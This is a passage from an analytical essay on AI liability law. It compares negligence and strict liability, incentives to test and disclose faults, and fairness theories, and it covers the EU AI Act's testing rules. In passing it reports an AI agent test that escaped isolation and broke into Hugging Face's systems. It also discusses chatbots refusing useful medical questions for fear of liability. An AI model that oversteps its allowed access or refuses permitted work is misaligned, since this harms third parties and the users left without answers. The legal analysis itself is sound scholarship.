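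Suppose a developer could add a safeguard for $1 million that would prevent all the harm from a risk. There is a 95% chance that the risk is mild and would cause $900,000 of harm, and a 5% chance that it is severe and would cause $10 million. The expected harm is $1.355 million, so the developer should add the safeguard. But if it doesn't and the risk proves mild, a court using hindsight will decide that $1 million was too much to spend to prevent $900,000 of harm. The developer therefore pays only if the risk is severe. Its expected liability is $500,000, less than the price of the safeguard, so it leaves the safeguard out.

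The article *Ex-post right, ex-ante wrong* proposes that in some cases a company should be liable if its conduct was unreasonable by the standard at the time of sale or at trial. The developer would then pay either way, so it would add the safeguard. The article found no reported lawsuit over a product that was unreasonable when sold but reasonable by the time of trial.

### Failures that no known precaution prevents

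Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, doubts that negligence can give AI developers the right incentives. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he describes an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI developer used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

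Weil thinks that under a negligence rule, OpenAI would probably owe nothing if it ran all the usual tests and someone then got around the model's safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He thinks the responsible choice may sometimes be to wait until safety techniques improve, which negligence gives developers no reason to do. He would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as the law does to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

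Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing precautions, as Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. After the test in the worked example, $5 million of expected harm remains. Suppose the developer could spend $1.5 million researching a better test that would catch half of the flaws the existing test misses. That would prevent about $2.5 million of harm, so a strictly liable developer would fund the research and save about $1 million overall. Under negligence, a developer that has run every established test already owes nothing, so it gains nothing by inventing another. It might even lose, because courts could expect it to use the new test from then on.

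Weil was answering van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued that negligence liability can also push a company beyond what regulators require, because courts treat falling short of industry standards as a sign of carelessness. That pressure works on companies that lag behind the others, but it has little effect on the leading developer, which has no industry standard to catch up with.

Ramakrishnan argues in a 2026 article that releasing a model can itself be careless. He is replying to Weil, who wrote in a manuscript that July that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 decision of Pennsylvania's highest court, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that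 if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

Judges tend to stay out of decisions such as which route a driver takes, but Ramakrishnan attributes this to social custom. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but not that a company may release a potentially dangerous AI system because its behaviour is hard to predict. A jury would also hear only a general instruction about reasonable care, which doesn't distinguish between care and activity. A developer that told the jury it had been unable to make its model safe would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this argument. The developers had all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case.

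This is a good answer for a model that its developer knew to be dangerous, but it does little for the first victims of a careful release. In the cricket case, a woman hit by a ball in the road outside the ground lost her claim. Batsmen had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, so the club was not careless to keep playing. A jury would probably also find it reasonable to release the chatbot with the rare dosage fault, because it injures so few of the people it answers. Anna would then pay for her own hospital stay, even though negligence law can apply to the decision to release.

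Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about proof. Weil argues that a victim will struggle to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, since nobody can trace a model's answer through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard and was last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him, and the captain did not turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Judges might be just as generous to someone injured by a model that the developer had barely tested. If so, the last line of the table is too pessimistic, though a developer that expects to avoid liability for lack of proof would still be tempted to skip the test.

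### Bearing the costs without the benefits

A stronger objection to strict liability is that a developer would bear all of a model's costs but receive only some of its benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters especially for general-purpose models, which he compares to computers and the internet. A model might teach programming so well that thousands of people find better jobs, but the developer would receive only their subscription fees. If one student used the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency account, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft.

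The rare dosage fault shows how strict liability could change a model's behaviour. The chatbot causes $2,000 of harm a day across 20,000 dosage conversations, or 10 cents each. If the developer earns 2 cents from each conversation, it could refuse all dosage questions, giving up $400 a day to save $2,000. If a good answer is worth another 50 cents to the user, users would lose $10,000 a day.

The result is different if the developer has a cheap fix, such as the $200-a-day check against a medicines database. If the check works, the developer would pay for it and keep answering the questions rather than lose $400 by refusing them. This supports Weil's reply that liability mostly pushes developers towards safer designs when such designs exist. Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest where no cheap fix exists and the model's answers are still worth having.

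Developers know that liability can tempt them to refuse useful questions. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, in which the company criticises "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Under negligence, a developer would pay only if giving the information was unjustified, so in theory it would have no reason to refuse useful questions. In practice, juries make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for the winner. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can therefore make developers too cautious as well, and suggests that judges dismiss weak claims early.

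Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In 2018 Shavell took the same position on risky activities in general. Ramakrishnan replies that even a large subsidy would not change any decision about how the model behaves. If the government gave the developer $1 billion a year, refusing dosage questions would still save it $1,600 a day. Only a subsidy for those particular answers would help, and he doubts that any government could target subsidies that precisely.

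Ramakrishnan seems right about this, but the alternative is less attractive than it sounds. A subsidy of 10 cents per dosage answer would exactly cancel the developer's liability, so taxpayers would in effect pay for the injuries. Under negligence, the patients pay instead. Weil calls letting developers pass their risks to other people "a poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The patient who takes the wrong dose benefits no more from the chatbot than the users who got good answers, yet she pays on behalf of all of them. Ramakrishnan sees a case for a government scheme that compensates people injured by AI, but not for making them win a lawsuit first.

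Weil also expects strict liability to slow AI down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. This is true if developers and their customers receive most of the benefits, since customers will pay higher prices for a model that is worth it. It is less likely to be true of free chatbots or of research tools that mainly benefit future patients.

Vaccines benefit more than their buyers because they also protect people who have not taken them. Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits have probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. They nearly did so to the American whooping cough vaccine in the 1980s, but strict liability for unforeseeable harm was not the main problem, since most states already followed the lenient rule in comment k. Later research found little support for the parents' claims. When courts can't tell what caused an injury, they may make a company pay for harm it did not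 cause, whichever rule they apply. Chatbot developers could face the same difficulty in the suicide cases.

Congress also replaced those lawsuits with a fund for injured children, so the vaccine example is at least as good an argument for replacing liability with a fund as for replacing strict liability with negligence.

Strict liability might fit some uses of AI better than others. Weil would limit it to harm from a model's abnormal dangers, so it would not cover a student's theft after a programming course. Ramakrishnan objects that this boundary is hard to draw. A model that attacks power grids on its own is abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is too. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, draws the line by field instead. He argues that making the business pay regardless of fault can, under certain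 conditions, encourage safety innovation better than negligence does, but he would keep financial and legal AI mainly under existing law.

A strict rule can also discourage developers from adding imperfect safeguards. If a chatbot that recognises most suicidal users counted as malfunctioning whenever it missed one, adding the feature could increase the developer's liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this kind of burden a "perfection tax". He argues that the original meaning of section 402A avoids it, because adequately warned people do not expect a product to be free of all risk. His reading would relieve the developer of this burden but leave the users whom the safeguard missed with their losses.

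### Why developers may avoid looking

The worked example assumes that victims always trace their injuries to the model and win their claims. If they are compensated for only some of the harm, strict liability gives the developer less incentive to test. The $2 million test is worthwhile for the developer only if it expects to pay for at least 41% of the harm. Victims of the flattery update, or of an agent that nobody can trace, would recover far less than that.

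Testing can also make claims easier to win. Suppose victims would recover half of the harm if the developer had no test records. Skipping the test would then cost the developer $5 million on average. If test records didn't affect claims, running the test would cost $4.55 million, so the developer would run it. But if the records helped lawyers show what the model can do, and victims then recovered 80% of the harm, running the test would cost $6.05 million, and the developer would save money by skipping it.

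Ramakrishnan thinks tort law in general has a serious weakness because it can discourage companies from studying their products' risks. Such research produces evidence about the harm a product can cause, and it also shows that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. In other industries, regulators offset this disincentive by requiring tests and reports. He thinks American AI developers face much less of that pressure, and that society depends heavily on them to discover the risks of their own models.

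He also argues that strict liability would make the problem worse. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will have more trouble proving that the attacker used it than if the developer had hosted it and kept logs. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer an incentive to choose the less traceable release. Under negligence, however, a court could also find that publishing the model was careless, while under strict liability the developer's reasons for publishing it would not matter.

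Under negligence, good records can help the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts already give voluntary AI standards some legal force, because they judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. It concludes that documenting risk management can both make AI safer and reduce developers' costs. In the worked example, if victims win claims for half of the harm and the court expects the test, skipping it costs the developer $5 million. Running it costs $2.05 million, because the developer can use the test report as its defence.

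While strict liability discourages evidence of what a model did, negligence discourages developers from recording their suspicions about it. In a negligence suit over the flattery update, the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off would be some of the best evidence against OpenAI, and a cautious lawyer might advise testers not to write such impressions down. Under strict liability the remark would hardly matter, because the company would owe the same amount whatever its testers had felt.

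Negligence suits make some of this evidence public. Families who must prove fault have a reason to search a company's files, and what they find can damage its reputation more than the award does. Ramakrishnan takes this argument seriously but does not think it justifies making injured people do extra work for the public's benefit. The families suing OpenAI have also had a separate reason to look for evidence of fault, because it can increase what a jury awards.

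A developer faces a similar choice when it discovers a fault after release. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) is about companies deciding whether to recall products. A car maker can't recall a car without telling its owner, and the announcement may prompt owners who have already had accidents to sue. The developer of a hosted model can fix it overnight without telling anyone. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to fix the model but also to keep the fix quiet. If the fix prevents $5 million in future claims and announcing it would lead to $8 million in claims over past injuries, the cheapest course is to fix the model without announcing it.

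Every liability rule that makes a developer pay for past harm gives it some reason to hide that harm, so changing the rule would not remove the problem. Lawmakers can require developers to test, keep logs and report injuries, and can penalize those that fail to report. The EU's new directive does part of this by letting courts presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work before harm occurs, and he considers liability without such checks partly counterproductive.

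### What rivals learn for free

Liability also does not reward a developer for what other companies learn from its tests and failures. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, treats safety research as a public good. Many developers can use the same idea at once, and they are hard to stop from copying it. A developer that pays for the research gets only part of its value, so companies do too little of it even if they expect to pay for all the harm their own models cause.

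If the test in the worked example cost $6 million instead of $2 million, a strictly liable developer would skip it, because it would save the developer only about $4.95 million on average. But if four rivals were about to release models with the same flaw, and the developer published what it found, the five companies together would save nearly $25 million, about four times the price of the test. Even so, a liability rule that makes each company pay only for its own harm would not get any of them to run it.

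The same problem affects the order of release. When the first chatbot of a new kind injures someone, rival developers can learn of the fault from the news and correct their own models at little expense. Strict liability makes the first developer compensate the victims, while a development-risk defence leaves the victims with the loss. Rivals pay nothing towards it under either rule. Strict liability therefore gives each developer some reason to let another go first. That delay may be welcome if companies are racing to release models too early, but the rule penalises the company that makes the discovery.

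Weil suggests prizes, other subsidies and private donations to pay for safety research. Competitors could also share the cost of testing, or pay jointly for injuries they all learn from, as Japanese drug companies do for unforeseen side effects. They would still have to be willing to publish their failures. Weil also notes that a race between companies can distort their decisions in ways that neither liability nor research subsidies fully correct.

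### What happened to innovation in other industries

The theory can't show how large any of these effects are. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains that damages equal to the harm should lead companies to make safer products, but adds that a completely safe product is rarely worth the price. The best-known studies measure research, new products and patents, and have found effects in both directions.

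*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, a 1993 study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, used insurance data to compare American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research spending and new products. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more innovation, but at very high levels the effect was negative. For a company with average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The increase was clearer in research on products than in research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer products.

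The study compares companies that differed in many ways besides their liability, so those other differences may explain part of the pattern. For example, a company that makes complicated machines may have both more lawsuits and more engineers. The study controlled for some of these differences, but it had no sudden change in the law to examine.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case closer to an experiment. Vitek, a small American company, made jaw implants that broke down inside patients' bodies. It went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon for the implants. DuPont eventually won nearly all the cases, but they were expensive, and DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted the supply.

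Galasso and Luo compared how patents for implants (excluding jaw implants) and patents for medical devices that do not stay in the body changed after 1990. Both groups faced much the same medical market, but only the implant makers depended on suppliers who had come to fear lawsuits. Patents for implants fell by about 36% relative to patents for the other devices. The suppliers' own patents on materials did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

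Thousands of small companies build products on a few developers' AI models, much as implant makers depended on a few chemical companies. Under the EU's new directive, a developer can owe the whole loss when its model makes someone else's app dangerous. If a hospital's dosage app brings the developer $50,000 a year and one lawsuit could cost it $5 million, the developer may forbid medical uses. The companies that would have built those apps would lose the most, and a study of only the developers' own research might miss that loss.

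DuPont lost little by leaving the implant market, which was a tiny part of its business, but a frontier developer earns a large part of its revenue from business customers and can't easily abandon them all. The developer can also watch how a hosted model behaves inside a customer's app and correct it, which DuPont could not do with Teflon in a patient's jaw. The comparison with DuPont fits best when a use of the model is small and risky, such as an app for a rare disease, which earns the developer little and which it may not want to monitor.

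In an earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect. After several American states limited what patients could recover from doctors, medical device patents fell in those states, most of all in the fields where patients sue most often. A likely reason is that doctors buy less equipment that prevents mistakes when they are less afraid of being sued. By the same logic, a business that must pay for its chatbot's errors will pay more for a safer model or for software that checks the model's answers.

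The studies suggest that moderate liability encourages companies to improve their products, while a sudden, unpredictable risk can drive away suppliers who earn little from the market. Frontier developers are far richer than most of the companies in these studies and may be less sensitive to ordinary claims. But their possible losses are much larger and harder to predict, and Viscusi and Moore found that liability reduced innovation under those conditions.

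None of these studies measured how many tests a company ran before release, or how many useful products it withheld. Patents are an especially poor measure for AI, because developers keep much of their safety work secret and improve their models without patenting each change. Researchers could learn more from the EU's new liability rules. Once the rules in Munich and Manchester differ, a chatbot may answer the same question about medicines differently in the two cities. Researchers could ask the same chatbots a few thousand such questions from both cities, before and after the developers' next major updates, and count the refusals and wrong doses.

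## Fairness arguments from profit, consent and imposed risk

Even if liability had no effect on how developers test or release their models, somebody would have to pay Anna's hospital bill. Legal theorists and philosophers have long debated who ought to pay for accidents, regardless of which rule prevents more of them. Three of their arguments favour making the developer pay: it profits from the risk, it exposes people to a danger they do not pose to it, and it is in effect experimenting on the public. Two of these arguments are weaker in Anna's case than one might expect.

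### Burdens and benefits

Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the accidents typical of its activity, however careful it was. The idea comes from the workers' compensation laws that England and the United States introduced around 1900. Under these laws, employers pay for work injuries without anyone having to prove fault, because injuries are part of the cost of running a factory.

Gregory Keating, an American legal theorist, has defended enterprise liability as fair for about three decades. In *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, he starts from the premise that fairness requires a just distribution of burdens and benefits. The accidental injuries typical of an activity are among its burdens. He concludes that the people who benefit from the activity should normally bear the cost of those injuries, whether or not they did anything wrong. The cost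 should not stay with the injured person or fall on unrelated activities.

Keating also compares this rule with negligence in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. He considers enterprise liability more reasonable whenever a business can spread the cost of blameless accidents among everyone who benefits from the risk. In the rare-failure case, negligence leaves Anna with a bill of $40,000, while enterprise liability would add about one-fiftieth of a cent to the cost of each conversation. Anna can reasonably object to paying $40,000 to spare the other users a charge they could hardly object to.

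Much depends on which accidents count as typical. In a 1968 American case, *Bushey v. United States*, a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of the dry dock. The dock tilted and the ship slid off its blocks. Nobody could have predicted exactly what he did, but the government had to pay for the damage to the dock, because damage by crew members coming and going is a typical risk of keeping a ship there. By that standard, a wrong dose is a typical risk of a chatbot that answers medical questions, even if nobody could have found the particular fault that caused it.

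Making a company pay for an injury need not mean blaming it. This is one reply to the objection that a developer that tested thoroughly would be paying for bad luck. Keating's *Reasonableness and Risk* (2025) treats strict liability as a "conditional wrong" rather than merely a price for causing injuries. On this view, the developer does nothing wrong by releasing the chatbot, but it wrongs Anna if the chatbot injures her and the developer does not compensate her. The Minnesota court reasoned in much the same way about the ship that stayed at the dock in a storm.

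Liability for negligence also depends on luck. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 government study of drivers in Washington, D.C., in which a "good" driver, meaning one with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes. Almost everyone drives carelessly at times, but only the few who hit someone have to pay. A large business can turn such luck into a steady expense. The chatbot with the dosage fault injures about 18 people a year, at a cost of about $730,000, which its developer can plan for. A start-up with 10,000 conversations a day would injure someone about once in 55 years, so it would need insurance to make the expense steady.

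Keating's premise covers everyone who benefits from the chatbot, including users, so the developer can pass some of the cost on to them through the price. It only rules out making one user bear the whole loss. One problem is that people use a chatbot for many unrelated things. A programmer who never asks about medicines would help to pay for the dosage fault, which comes close to the spreading across unrelated activities that Keating wants to avoid. This hardly matters at a fiftieth of a cent, but it would if one use, such as running agents inside companies' networks, caused losses a thousand times as large.

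Keating's presumption also concerns physical injuries. It supports Anna's claim, and the Raine family's if ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, but it does not obviously support claims by Hugging Face or by someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice. The premise about benefits could extend to financial losses, since Hugging Face gained nothing from being OpenAI's accidental target.

### Risks that run one way

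George Fletcher made a fairness argument that does not depend on profit. His *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) contrasted two ways of deciding who pays. One weighs the costs and benefits of taking a risk, as Learned Hand did in the barge case. The other, which he called the paradigm of reciprocity, compares the risks that the two parties impose on each other. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he traced reciprocity to Kant's philosophy and cost-benefit weighing to utilitarianism.

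Fletcher assumes that everyone has an equal claim to security. People impose small risks on one another every day, and if those risks are roughly equal, an accident doesn't mean anyone was treated unfairly. But someone who imposes a risk "greater in degree and different in order" takes more than a fair share, and the victim has a right to compensation even if the risk was worth taking for society. For example, two planes flying near each other pose the same danger to each other, but the people in the houses below endanger neither plane. On Fletcher's view, those people can therefore claim compensation without proving negligence.

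Hugging Face fits this argument best because it was not running thousands of hacking agents that might break into OpenAI. If every large developer ran such tests, the risk among them could become mutual, like the risk between the two planes, and their claims against each other would weaken. But the wholesaler from the earlier example would keep its claim because it runs no agents.

Anna's position is less secure because Fletcher accepts unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. He discusses a man who sounded a car horn in thick fog to warn off a tug heading for the shore. The captain took the horn for a signal he was expecting and steered towards it. The man could not have known about the signal, so he did not have to pay. A developer could claim the same excuse if nobody could have discovered the dosage fault, and Fletcher's theory would then contain something close to the development-risk defence.

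The comparison is imperfect because the man with the horn had no reason to think he was missing anything, whereas a developer that releases a model partly to find its faults knows there are some it hasn't found. The developer could also have limited the risk from unknown faults by releasing the chatbot to fewer people or blocking medical questions for a few months. It could not have known about this fault, but it chose to expose millions of people to the risk of one. Its excuse is therefore weaker than the man's.

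Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no convincing moral reason for it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. In the wholesaler's case, both lead to the same answer as Fletcher's principle, because the wholesaler could not avoid the assistant and gained nothing from it. In Anna's case they conflict, because the chatbot was useful to her and she could have checked the packet, but the developer could have checked every dose against a medicines database for $200 a day.

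### Release as an experiment

The third argument is specifically about new technology. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) compares the iPhone with a new cancer drug. Regulators would have required about ten years of trials for the drug, but Apple could sell the phone straight away. Nobody knew then how near-universal smartphone use would affect people.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, whether or not the company calls it one, because unexpected effects are likely even after careful study. The people exposed to it therefore deserve protections like those given to research subjects.

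Van de Poel's case for gradual release resembles OpenAI's. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know the effects, society depends on it. Van de Poel proposes proceeding in small steps, but he attaches conditions that he derived by comparing three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code of the late 1940s.

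Chatbots meet some of van de Poel's 16 conditions. Developers monitor their hosted models and can withdraw them, as OpenAI did with the flattery update. They do less well on scaling up deliberately, since that update reached most users within two days. No democratically legitimate body approved the update, and users had little influence over it. Van de Poel also wants extra protection for vulnerable people, and OpenAI added parental controls only after Adam Raine's death. The last condition is that harm should be reversible or, failing that, that the people harmed should be compensated. He treats the conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, so a release that fails to meet one is not automatically wrong.

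Van de Poel's view does not make every new product an experiment. He counts Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, as clearly experimental, but not a new bridge of a familiar design. He also thinks that a technology can be experimental in one respect but not in others. Engineers have decades of experience with nuclear reactors, for example, but very little with storing nuclear waste for 10,000 years. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* treats being experimental as a matter of degree and allows that even a new bridge may be slightly experimental.

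A sliding scale suits AI well. By 2025 developers had plenty of experience with chatbots that gave wrong answers but little with teenagers who talked to a chatbot for months, and in 2026 they had almost none with thousands of agents working together. So the experiment argument is strongest for new kinds of failure, where victims also get the least help from negligence law.

*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) raises a different difficulty, which is that nobody controls a new technology from outside society the way a scientist controls an ordinary experiment from outside the system. This is a good objection for a model that anyone can download. But the developer of a hosted chatbot comes much closer to being an experimenter, because it decides which users get which version, collects the results and can stop the trial.

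Even if release is an experiment, van de Poel does not say who should pay the compensation. Research usually benefits people who took no part in it, and so does discovering a chatbot's fault, because rival developers can learn from it. If those who benefit should share the burden, the public ought to contribute. This is a serious argument for a public fund, but it depends on the developer sharing what it learned. A developer that corrects its own model and tells nobody keeps most of the benefit, so it would be odd to ask taxpayers to contribute.

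### What each person agreed to

Consent can mean agreeing to run a risk or agreeing to bear the loss if things go wrong. Volunteers in European drug trials accept the risks in writing, but the sponsor must still provide for compensation if they are harmed. So seeing a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does not mean a user has agreed to pay for them.

Adult users formally agree to bear most of the loss when they accept a developer's terms, but they cannot negotiate those terms or be told about faults that nobody has found yet. Van de Poel gives this lack of information as one reason informed consent works badly for experimental technology. Another is that requiring consent from everyone affected would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others.

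People can sensibly accept unknown risks, as early investors in a company do. Someone who seeks early access to a version labelled experimental has accepted more risk than someone whose usual chatbot changed overnight. The people who received OpenAI's flattery update were in the second group. They had accepted the company's terms, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to try a new way of scoring answers.

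A child who uses a chatbot has agreed to much less than an adult user has, despite the rule on parental permission that OpenAI cited against the Raine family. A parent who allows a child to use a chatbot for schoolwork has not agreed to months of conversations about suicide. The rule may be relevant to whether Adam's parents should have supervised him more closely, but it doesn't mean that he accepted the danger by using the product.

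Employees often have no real choice about using an AI system. Suppose the bookkeeping company tells a clerk to use its new assistant. The company accepted the developer's terms, but the clerk would risk the job by refusing. If the work injures the clerk, workers' compensation will usually pay without proof of fault, but it will not help if the assistant makes an error and the company dismisses the clerk for it. The OpenAI staff who tried the long-running model were closer to real volunteers, though they too worked for the company that ran the test.

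Third parties have not agreed to the risk. Hugging Face could not withdraw from OpenAI's test because it did not know it was involved, and the victims in Tumbler Ridge could not have avoided ChatGPT's alleged effect on their attacker by not using it themselves.

The law sometimes requires a third party's consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and bans systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company can meet that requirement because the person in the picture is identifiable. Nobody could have listed in advance the companies that OpenAI's agents might attack, so such victims could not have been asked for consent and have to be compensated instead.

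The table shows how far each argument supports payment by the developer in the four cases.

| Case | What the injured person had accepted | Profit | Imposed risk | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery update | The terms and a general warning | Weak, because most losses were financial | Weak, because users partly chose the risk | Fairly strong, because the model changed without their agreement |
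| Adam Raine's death | Nothing that should bind a 16-year-old | Strong, if ChatGPT contributed | Strong, on the same condition | Strong, because he was vulnerable |
| Hugging Face break-in | Nothing | Strong only if it extends to business losses | Strong | Strong, because OpenAI was running a test |
| Rare dangerous dose | The terms and a general warning | Strong | Disputed, because of the excuse of ignorance | Moderate, because wrong medical answers are familiar |

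### The AI Act's rules on testing

EU law already gives some people the protections that van de Poel describes. The rules cover pre-release tests, in real-world conditions, of high-risk AI systems such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Under Article 60, the company must submit a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it gives a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.

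Participants must give informed consent, except in some police tests where asking would defeat the purpose. The company must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how they can have a decision reversed, and give them a dated copy of their consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and "without any resulting detriment", which an employer testing a tool on its own staff would find hard to guarantee. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, lawmakers required these guarantees because of the consequences testing could have for individuals.

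The 2026 amendments did not change the consent and liability rules, but they widened the range of systems that companies can test in this way. Tests under Article 60 can now include AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and each country may set up its own scheme for a further group of products that includes cars and aircraft. The new testing provisions have applied since August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

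A company can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority agrees a plan with the company and supervises the work for a limited time. Every EU country must have access to one by August 2027. Authorities cannot fine a company under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for damage to third parties. The law thus separates proper conduct from liability for harm, as the Minnesota court did in 1910.

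The Act makes a tester liable "under applicable Union and national liability law", so it does not give the injured person a new claim. If national law requires proof of negligence, a participant must prove it, and if it allows the development-risk defence, the tester can use it. The Act also does not require the tester to insure participants, whereas the sponsor of a drug trial must. A participant who consented to a properly run test and was injured by an unforeseeable fault could receive no compensation.

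The testing rules would not have applied to any of the four cases, even in Europe. Three involve a general chatbot already on the market. The fourth, the Hugging Face break-in, began in a test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from the outside world, so there were no participants to ask for consent.

### Why an ordinary release carries less

A company that tests a recruitment tool on 200 job applicants in the EU must get their consent, while a developer can release a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without asking them. One reason for the difference is that the recruitment tool has not yet passed the checks that the AI Act requires before sale. This distinction makes sense for products with an approval stage, such as medicines, but no authority has to approve a general chatbot, so its developer decides when testing ends and release begins. The Act does require developers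 of the most capable models to evaluate them, attack them to find faults and report serious incidents. These duties may prevent some injuries, but they do not require developers to compensate people who are injured.

Practicality is a better reason not to require consent. A developer cannot explain an unknown fault to every user and get their signed consent, and the process would leave out third parties. But this justifies skipping consent, not compensation. If anything, a company that cannot ask people before exposing them to a risk has more reason to compensate them afterwards.

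The special protections of a test can reasonably lapse once people have used a product for years, because by then they know roughly what it does and can decide for themselves whether to use it. Lawmakers could apply this to AI by treating the first months after a major release as a continuation of the test, with the developer paying for injuries whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. The AI Act's limit of six months for tests, or twelve with an extension, would be a natural choice. In the earlier example, where doctors might take 200 days to notice the dosage fault, a twelve-month period would cover Anna and the other first victims.

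Developers update their models so often that they would need to know which updates restart the twelve-month period. The EU's product liability rules already have a test for substantial modifications that courts could borrow. Twelve months would also be too short for slow harms, such as the effect of ten years of daily conversations on a child's friendships, and the developer might no longer exist by the time such harms appeared.

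## Losses too large for one developer to pay

A big enough disaster could bankrupt a developer at once, leaving it unable to compensate anyone. A company that can't pay the damages it could owe is called judgment-proof. A large developer could easily pay the $730,000 a year for the dosage fault. But OpenAI's agents could have broken into a hospital network or a power company instead of Hugging Face, and the losses might then have reached billions of dollars.

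### Why damages deter less when a company can't pay

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent it, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. Suppose a company with $10 billion of assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so the risk costs it $100 million on average. It would therefore refuse to pay $300 million for a safeguard that removed the risk. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover a tenth of their losses. Shareholders would lose their investment but would owe nothing more.

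A developer that could not pay for all the losses it might cause has little reason to insure itself fully, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The problem affects every liability rule, but not equally. Under strict liability, a company gains nothing from making a disaster smaller if even the smaller one would bankrupt it. Under negligence, taking enough care could save the company because it would not be liable.

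Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability with the example of a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might escape liability by choosing the safer one. He adds that a company's lawyers could then argue for extra precautions as protection against bankruptcy.

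Even an AI developer worth $2 trillion might be unable to pay for $1 trillion in losses, because most of its value would come from expected profits, which would shrink after such a disaster. A valuation on that scale is realistic, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

Negligence liability deters only partly when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. If the developer has $900 billion, a 1% chance of losing it all costs $9 billion on average. Negligence liability therefore deters the riskier release only if the extra profit is below $9 billion, although that release adds $40 billion of expected harm. Deterrence also depends on the court accepting that the safer release was careful, which a jury may doubt after $1 trillion of damage.

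Ramakrishnan's second example has enough numbers to test his claim. A developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes. A disaster would cost $200 billion and has a 2% chance of happening if there is no programme. The table gives average costs in millions of dollars, assuming that victims can always prove their case.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus all expected harm | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost if the court expects the advanced programme | Developer's cost if the court expects the comprehensive programme |
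|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
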